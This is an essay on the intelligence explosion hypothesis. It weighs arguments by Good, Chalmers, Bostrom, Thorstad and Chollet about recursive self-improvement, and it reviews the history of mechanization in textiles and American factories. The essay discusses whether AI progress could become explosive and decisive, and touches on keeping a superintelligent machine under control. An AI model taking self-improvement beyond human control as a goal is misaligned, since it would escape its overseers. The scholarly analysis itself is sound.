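# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the record of automation reaching ever more skilled work

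## What an intelligence explosion is, and the terms the question needs

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation of systems would build a better one, and advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. The name comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.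 He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Others came close to the idea before Good. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cites an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that the synthesis of automata could become explosive. Writers on the subject now also cite Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (1951) alongside Good's paper. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge supplied the idea's other famous name, the singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected machines of greater than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and said he would be surprised if the first of them appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a way this might not happen, in which hardware progress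 levels off because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find its origin unclear but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and perhaps coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI systems might pass the human level very quickly. In a December 2008 post called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively) when applied to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace was the least likely result.

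### Four claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using the same words for four different claims: that AI helps to build AI, that AI research is fully automated, that AI progress accelerates by itself, and that an intelligence explosion occurs. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

AI already helps to build AI. For example, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that develop them. People call this "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term in different senses. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Yampolskiy uses it more strictly, for a system that also gets better at improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues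 report that two writers at the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. This report uses the broad sense, in which AI systems contribute to building better AI systems whether or not progress speeds up, because it assumes nothing about the outcome. Computer chips have improved through a similar loop for decades without an explosion, as better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips.

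Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can make technological improvements on its own, at least as good as those of human researchers and at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it. If a company instead replaced each researcher with one AI system that worked at the same speed and had ideas of the same quality, its research would be fully automated, but it would progress at the same rate as before. A real company would run many more than one system per departed researcher, and it would improve them. Even then, progress would speed up only if the growth of this research workforce more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, which automation alone does not guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues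 therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, whether human researchers or chips. One test is how long each doubling takes. Suppose that, with those inputs fixed, the efficiency of AI software doubles in twelve months. If the next two doublings take sixteen and then twenty-one months, progress is slowing down. If every doubling takes twelve months, growth is exponential and steady. If the next two take nine and then seven months, progress is accelerating. Economists state the same condition as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if software that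 is one per cent better produces improvements more than one per cent faster. Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Progress could slow down in a laboratory with no humans, and it could accelerate with people still at work, as long as their number did not have to grow.

Even self-sustaining acceleration can be slight. Doubling times that shrink from twelve months to eleven and then to ten satisfy the definition, but hardly anyone outside the industry would notice. The acceleration can also stop, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Some parts also have little room for improvement. They give the example of the code that carries out the basic calculations on a chip. If it runs at 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, no researcher, human or artificial,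 can do more than double that efficiency. They also distinguish the narrow skill of finding better algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter in the rest of the economy. A system could improve rapidly at finding algorithms, where a computer can check every result quickly, and so accelerate software efficiency while the broad capabilities improved at an ordinary pace.

Two papers from September 2026 define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, an endless series of doublings fits into two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and simple growth equations produce one whenever each doubling takes the same fixed fraction (below one) of the time of the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point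 out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that no machine will do this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They define an explosion more loosely, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. At twelve times today's pace, for example, a year's progress would take a month.

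From here on, "intelligence explosion" has this second sense. Unlike the infinite version, it describes something that could actually happen and that people could observe. Its boundary is vague, and Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test for when an explosion begins still has to be worked out. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion that runs on software advances alone. The growth spurts show why it is not sufficient, since the acceleration must also be steep and last long enough for years' worth of progress to accumulate.

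### How a frontier model is made

The steps a company takes to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, show where AI could enter the process. Researchers begin with ideas: a change to the structure of the network, a new source of training data, a different way to reward good answers. Most ideas are wrong or useless, so the researchers test them, usually on smaller models, and look for signs that the gains will hold at full size. The ideas that pass go into a large training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text and other data. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Further rounds of training follow, and in fields such as mathematics and coding the model now often generates its own attempts and learns from whether they succeed. The company then deploys the finished model, running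 many copies for customers and for its own researchers, who use it to build the successor. The *generation time* is the time between the deployment of one generation and the next, and the speed of any feedback loop depends on it.

All of these stages use *compute*, meaning computing hardware in use, except coming up with ideas, and that stage uses it too if an AI system does the work. Training compute is used for the large runs, experimental compute for the trials that precede them, and inference compute for running finished models. The amount of inference compute therefore determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. They found no public data on the share that AI companies use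 to run models as researchers. That share matters because an automated laboratory would need inference compute to run its researchers, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

Hardware progress in AI means better chips and more of them. Software progress means getting more out of existing chips through better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research. It is often measured by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, improved algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. GPT-2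 is very small by present standards, so the figure is weak evidence about gains at the frontier.

Hardware and software progress feed back at very different speeds. A better chip design needs factories to produce it, and a bigger data centre needs construction and electricity, so each cycle of the hardware loop takes years. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, so they concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone. However, the company can do this only once the improved system exists. If the system needs a new three-month training run, the software loop is still far faster than the hardware loop, but each cycle takes months, and making years of progress per cycle would require very large steps. Money creates a third loop, in which more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still more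 capable systems. This loop is plainly already running, though it is also limited by how quickly chips can be supplied.

### Tasks, jobs and the relevance of past automation

Whether AI can "do AI research" is hard to answer with a yes or no, because research is a job made up of many tasks, and AI may automate some of them but not others. A task is a unit of work that someone can give to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. An AI researcher chooses a question, reads earlier work, writes code, launches an experiment, finds out why it crashed, interprets the result and decides whether to go on. If an AI system is excellent at writing the code but poor at choosing the question, it can automate the coding, but the researcher still has a job, perhaps with a different mix of tasks.

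Economists call a machine a *substitute* for a person if it does a task in the person's place, so that more machines mean less need for people in that task. They call it a *complement* if it makes the person's work more valuable, as a telescope does for an astronomer. The same machine can be both, substituting for people in one task and complementing them in another. When a coding system writes in a minute what used to take a day, it replaces the programmer's typing and makes knowing what to write more valuable.

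Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks, each of which takes a tenth of the time and none of which can be skipped. If machines do nine of them instantly and a person does the tenth at the old speed, the project runs ten times faster, and making the machines better at their nine tasks cannot speed it up further. The remaining task is a *bottleneck*, and the person who does it is more valuable than ever. Automating that task as well removes the limit, which automating the other nine could not do. People can rearrange real projects to need less of the slow task, but the example shows why both sides care so much about the last few things that AI cannot do.

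The intelligence explosion hypothesis also connects the future of AI to the history of automation in work such as spinning and bookkeeping. Good's machine surpassed people at everything, but the hypothesis as researchers now discuss it requires only that machines become able to do AI research, whatever happens in nursing or plumbing. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Vinge listed "automation replacing higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms by which people would recognise the approach of the Singularity. His prediction assumes a *capability chain*, a ranking of human tasks by the skill they demand, which machines climb from simple manual work up to original research.

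The historical record can test that picture. If machines have taken over work in rising order of skill, then research looks like a later step in the same progression. If they have taken over whatever work engineers could reduce to explicit steps, whether skilled or not, then the tasks that make up research are a much better guide to its automation than its rank on the chain. The record also shows how often people have kept a *human niche*, meaning work they still do after machines have surpassed them at most other work. The tenth task would be a niche of this kind within AI research.

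## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its premises

Good moved in a single step from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity to an intelligence explosion. That step bundles together several claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others. Restated for AI research rather than for all intellectual work, they are:

1. Machines will come to do AI research as well as the best people do it.
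2. Better machines will design still better ones.
3. The gains will outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.
4. No other input, such as chips, electricity or data, will hold progress back.
5. The result will be large enough and fast enough to be decisive, in the sense that whoever leads at the start ends up beyond anyone else's reach.

The claims about research ability, design, difficulty and inputs together imply an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the separate question of whether it would be decisive at length in 2008. Philosophers have argued most about whether the gains will outpace the growing difficulty.

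### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's reasoning as three steps. First, people will build AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon after that, they will build AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build the next machine.

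He offers two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. To get from AI to AI+, he argues that the method behind the first human-level system will probably be *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Some methods aren't extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method until it yields geniuses, and emulating a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, does look extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

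The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers have an intelligence of 1 and the best system they can build has an intelligence of 1.1. Because that system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that the best system it can build is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best they could build, or at least 1.21. At the same rate, the next generation reaches 1.33 and the twenty-fifth exceeds 10. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one buildable type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

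His evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) raises two objections to this example. First, the example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it can't show that returns stay high generation after generation. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis a conjecture.

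Chalmers takes "soon" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept every step of his argument and still expect thirty years to pass between the first AI+ and superintelligence. That change would be momentous but too slow to count as an explosion. He thinks years would also be a reasonable guess, because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. The speed of the process therefore depends on this extra assumption about hardware, not on the proportionality thesis.

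### How improvement can continue without getting far

Chalmers lists ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped just below it. People might also not be intelligent enough to design something more intelligent than themselves. He takes the possibility of diminishing returns more seriously than either of these.

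Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow, because the improvements may shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human makers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but they never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

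Gains can also shrink without imposing a ceiling. If successive gains are 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10 per cent, and so on, intelligence eventually passes any given level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. That is less than two years if a generation lasts a day, and more than 150 years if each generation needs a three-month training run. The pace of growth therefore depends on the generation time as well as the size of the gains. Chalmers similarly notes that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

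### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the growing difficulty into the calculation itself. Thorstad gives his equation as follows:

*speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total. If recalcitrance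 falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

In Bostrom's explosive model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Human designers working at constant effort double a system's capability every 18 months until the system begins to contribute. If its contribution equals theirs at first and then grows with its intelligence, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the equation gives infinite intelligence 18 months after the system begins to contribute.

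He supports this assumption with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and with advances in software. Steady doubling under constant effort would mean that each further unit of capability takes less effort as the total rises. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. He cites economic research showing that the effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But this confuses effort per doubling with effort per unit of capability, which is what Bostrom means by recalcitrance. A late doubling adds far more units than an early one. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold even though the effort per doubling rose. Thorstad's other objection is stronger.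 A chip with a million times more transistors isn't a million times more intelligent, so the falling effort per transistor doesn't show that the effort per unit of intelligence fell at anything like the same rate.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the ambitious hypothesis that intelligence will then grow exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

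Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that very rapid growth sustained through many orders of magnitude would be extraordinary. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population with a curve that ran to infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that advocates owe "many excellent reasons" for their growth claims, and that low confidence is appropriate until they supply them. Chalmers divides the burden of proof more evenly, asking critics to name the obstacle that would stop the process and advocates to show that no such obstacle exists. The burden surely depends on the size of the claim, since a thousandfold rise in intelligence needs far more support than a few years in which AI research runs ten times faster. Acceleration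 also does not have to follow Bostrom's curve. Ord's work for Forethought describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs to infinity.

Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. This is plausible but not decisive, since Moore's law continued for decades while research productivity fell. Companies kept increasing their research effort, and an automated laboratory could do the same. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the economists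 Davidson and Halperin derive the condition for explosive growth, which is that the feedback loops must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks is the ten-task example applied to algorithms and hardware. He infers that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A laboratory held to ten times its old speed by the slow task would still do a decade's work in a year. A bottleneck of this size would rule out unlimited acceleration, but not an explosion in the looser sense.

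Chips overheat when engineers force too much energy through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. These limits count heavily against endless growth and against any explosion that needs rapid advances in chips. They matter less for a software-driven explosion, which would use existing chips, though software must also have limits.

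Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. For chess and Go, however, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold each decade. Both descriptions are correct, but they don't measure how much better the program would be at designing its successor.

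### What the defenders keep

Two replies concede part of the hypothesis and defend the rest. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as a strong one and much easier to defend, though they also think evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible.

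This narrowing answers much of Thorstad's case, because several of his objections apply fully only to growth through many orders of magnitude. Rapid progress short of an explosion may be dangerous, but it can't support predictions that depend on machines with almost unlimited powers.

The argument also assumes that copies of an AI system add to research effort as extra human researchers would. In an exchange about *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that running two copies isn't like hiring two researchers, because people bring different ideas and training, while the copies are identical. A co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory could duplicate at will. The copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, and the laboratory would avoid the problem that each extra recruit tends to be weaker than the last. The critic accepted that a few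 Avas would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots. An automated laboratory would get much of its extra effort from copies, so if a thousand copies do the work of only a hundred varied researchers, research effort grows more slowly than the number of copies suggests.

Some companies still expect growing returns. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", which seem to be methods that get more out of the same hardware. According to the passage, each new multiplier adds to the effect of the earlier ones, and Anthropic's model Claude will eventually discover them by itself, faster and faster. Gains that multiply one another produce only steady exponential growth if the discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The predicted acceleration therefore depends entirely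 on the discoveries speeding up, and the company making that prediction has a commercial interest in it.

### Whether intelligence can grow apart from its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that improving a brain is not enough to increase intelligence, which also depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and a vocabulary of a few thousand words. Even today, people with extremely high IQs don't have proportionately extreme achievements. Most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so Chollet thinks a better brain on its own would achieve as little as a faster conveyor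 belt in an otherwise unchanged factory. He says that civilisation, rather than an individual brain, improves itself, and that it does so at a roughly linear pace because each advance meets new bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered François Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the real world is full of patterns and most of those possible problems have none. A method that learns a coin's bias from earlier tosses works for any biased coin and loses little when the coin is fair. He argues that one intelligence can likewise be far more general than another, and gives the example of human brains, which evolved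 on Earth but still functioned on the Moon.

Yudkowsky's reply to the argument from environment and culture is that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and this did not stop humans from becoming much more capable. Minds can need some experience without needing decades of it. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, with no record of human games, it surpassed what human players had learned over many generations. A machine therefore doesn't always need human culture to pass the human level. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can easily generate and score endless games. AI research is only partly like this. A computer can check whether new code runs faster, but a laboratory has to run compute-intensive experiments to learn whether a new training method works at full scale.

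Yudkowsky is right that world economic output has not grown linearly, which refutes Chollet's description of progress. But exponential growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion, so the example does not establish the opposite view. Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design is more relevant. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guesses that progress might speed up only fifty times, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. Even a fivefold speedup would mean that human thinking is a serious constraint today. Chollet's essay is most convincing when it argues that other inputs will not keep up. It gives little reason to think that better minds are impossible or would make no difference.

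### What "intelligence" measures

Chollet later said in an interview, published as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that his first reason for questioning the explosion idea was that it relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a similar objection first among those of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that people who predict ever faster growth in intelligence haven't made clear how to measure it. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A mind that reached the same thoughts a thousand times sooner would not necessarily be able to think any new ones.

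Chalmers restates the argument so that it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence that humans, mice and computers all share. He needs only some capacity, G, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. He then needs a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. G could be programming ability, and H could be some kind of reasoning.

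The argument survives in a more testable form if G is AI research ability, which is a natural choice. An observer can measure how long a laboratory takes to reach a stated result with a stated amount of compute, and whether that time shrinks as AI systems do more of the work. This also avoids much of the problem with scales, because changing the units doesn't change when a laboratory reaches a result. If advances that would have taken five years at the old pace arrived within six months, that would be an intelligence explosion on any scale.

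Even as restated, the premises could be false, because a system could improve at some research tasks and not at others. Chollet has since compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*. By this distinction, a system that improves only at familiar kinds of research might speed up a laboratory for a while, then stall when the work requires a new approach.

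Even if research ability did explode, it would be decisive only if other abilities rose with it. Machines might become superb at programming but little better at science, persuasion or war, a possibility Chalmers calls a *correlation obstacle*. He adds that an AI that does research needn't have these abilities itself if it can build systems that do. That makes the obstacle smaller, but even a brilliant AI researcher would need results from patients to build a system that excels at medicine, and trials take time. Chollet's point about the environment is persuasive here. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster progress in the models from their wider effects on society and the economy, which depend mostly on deployment and adoption. The models could improve explosively while hospitals, factories and governments changed much more slowly.

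## What "higher" skill means, and which work machines took over before computers

The argument's first premise is that machines will come to do AI research as well as the best people. This premise often rests on the claim that automation has taken over increasingly skilled work. Testing that claim requires a ranking of tasks by skill that doesn't depend on which tasks machines already do. If "low-skilled" means "already done by a machine", the claim is true by definition.

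### Four rankings that disagree

The most familiar way to rank skill is by training time. Alba Edwards, who classified occupations for the US Census Bureau, used it in 1917, and *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) bases its categories on his. Edwards called a manual occupation skilled if it needed long training or an apprenticeship, along with some judgement and dexterity. Semi-skilled work needed little or no preparation, and labourers supplied mainly physical strength.

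Another way is to rank tasks by pay. Wages are easy to observe, but they depend on how many people can do the work and how much buyers want it, as well as on its difficulty.

Tasks also differ in how completely they can be written down as steps that require no judgement. Economists who study computers call a task routine if it can be fully written down this way. A ranking of tasks by how hard they are to write down puts long multiplication near the bottom, although children need years of school to learn it, and recognising a friend's face near the top, although nobody trains for it.

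The remaining ranking orders tasks by how hard they are for machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that ranks tasks by how productive people are at them compared with machines. As technology improves, machines take over from the bottom, where people have the smallest advantage. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, used this model to interpret their findings but could not test it, because their data did not show how large an advantage people had at each task. Automation always climbs this ranking because the model defines it that way. Outside the model, people usually learn where a task ranks only when engineers try to build a machine to do it, so the ranking is of little use for prediction.

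These rankings often put the same work in very different places. Sorting leather for shoes needed only a good eye, which puts it low on training time, yet workers in the most modern American shoe factories of the 1890s still did it by hand. Chess and weaving are a more striking example. Chess has completely explicit rules (though they don't determine which move is good), while weaving depends on practised hands. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) describes how the clergyman Edmund Cartwright proposed a weaving machine in 1784, citing as a precedent an automaton that was then playing chess in London. The automaton was a fraud, but about twenty years later a real machine was weaving cloth for sale, when no machine could yet play chess.

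### Spinning and weaving in Britain

Before the Industrial Revolution, spinning yarn by hand was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that around 1770 it occupied 8 per cent of the population, about 700,000 people, nearly all women and the rest children. Spinning machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

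Many women who lost spinning work did not find enough other work. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including replies from 1,563 parishes to an 1834 inquiry into poor relief. Women had little or irregular work in 34 per cent of these parishes and none in 14 per cent. He also matched some of the parishes to places the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. At that time women spun in more than 40 per cent of the matched places, and only one place reported little or irregular work. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work. Much else had changed in sixty years, and parishes answering an inquiry into poor relief may have had reasons to stress the shortage of work. But several blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

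Spinning seems to fit the idea that machines took over less skilled work first, since it was common work that women and children did at home. The order in which the fibres moved to machines fits less well. Allen notes that women shifted between spinning wool, flax and cotton, and earned similar amounts from each. If training or pay had set the order, all three should have moved to machines at about the same time. Inventors had commercially viable machines for cotton by the 1770s but did not manage to spin flax by machine until 1825, because of differences in the fibres rather than in the spinners' skills.

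Weaving came next, partly because of what had happened to spinning. Cheap yarn flooded the market, and turning it into cloth became the bottleneck. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to Allen. Factory owners then installed power looms, and within a generation hand weaving had almost disappeared:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
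|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay also rose and then collapsed. In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. In the "golden age" from 1793 to 1817, weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have at that ratio, or about a third more than a labourer. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. A ranking of occupations by wage would therefore put weaving below labouring in 1768, above it in 1810 and far below it in 1850, although weavers were still doing essentially the same task.

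Allen argues that the high wages of the golden age brought the power loom into use early. The first commercially successful design, patented by William Horrocks in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passages of the shuttle across the loom) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could still compete because factory owners ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and employed women, who earned less than the hand weavers. They also had a new machine for preparing the thread, which let one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

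In Allen's cost model, at the cloth prices of the golden age, a loom with the thread-preparing machine needed only 33 picks a minute to undercut hand weaving. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 70, a speed that power looms reached only around 1820. The predicted 33 is close to the actual 35, which supports the model, though one match is limited evidence. In Ulster, weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although the power looms used for cotton needed only minor changes to weave it. Labour there was cheap, and power weaving took off only after the Famine, when the number of workers fell and wages rose. Allen acknowledges another historian's finding that linen looms also needed further technical adjustments, so wages probably explain much of the delay but not all of it.

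His similar account of spinning is more doubtful. Allen believes that women's rising wages made even the crude early spinning machines profitable. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, reject this, citing new evidence about what women and children earned, and find no high-wage economy in hand spinning. High pay apparently encouraged mechanization in weaving, but if Humphries and Schneider are right, machines can also take over badly paid work when they raise output enough.

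### Inside the factory: the American study of 1899

The British evidence covers whole occupations, but the best evidence about individual tasks comes from the United States, where Congress in 1894 ordered the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. His agents found pairs of establishments that made the same precisely specified product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes, one using traditional hand methods and the other the most modern machine methods. For every task, the agents recorded who did it, with what tools and power source, and how long it took. *Hand and Machine Labor*, published in 1899, covered 672 pairs of establishments, of which 626 made manufactured goods. The Commissioner thought the data too detailed to add up, and economists could analyse it properly only after digitising it.

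The study has two main weaknesses. The agents deliberately looked for the most advanced factories instead of choosing a random sample. They also often relied on the memories of people who had once used hand methods, because those methods were disappearing. In one case the information dated from 1813.

Atack and colleagues found that machine production cut the total time needed to make a product by a factor of seven on average. In their 2019 analysis of tasks that stayed the same under hand and machine production, steam power appeared to explain a large part of the time saved, but their later work reduced the share due to powered machinery to between a quarter and a third. About half of the tasks in the machine establishments used no power, yet workers did them faster than hand workers had, largely because each person specialised in a narrow part of the job.

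A shoemaker working by hand did 72 tasks, while the factory divided production into 173, of which 80 used steam power. Across all the products, Atack and colleagues found that only about 4 per cent of hand tasks disappeared, while a third of the factory tasks were new. The new tasks were often short, and together took up about 16 per cent of production time. They included looking after the steam engine, supervising, and inspecting the finished goods. Supervision and inspection became necessary because no single worker was responsible for the whole product any longer. The typical hand worker did two of the listed tasks, compared with one for the typical factory worker.

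Some of the most skilled work disappeared without being mechanized. A traditional shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a last, the wooden form on which he built the shoe. Carving took more than 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. Customers no longer got shoes made to their own measurements, so nobody had to trace their feet or carve lasts for them. Even ranking work by how hard it is to mechanize can therefore mislead, because it assumes that a machine must do what the person did.

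### Skilled workers often went first

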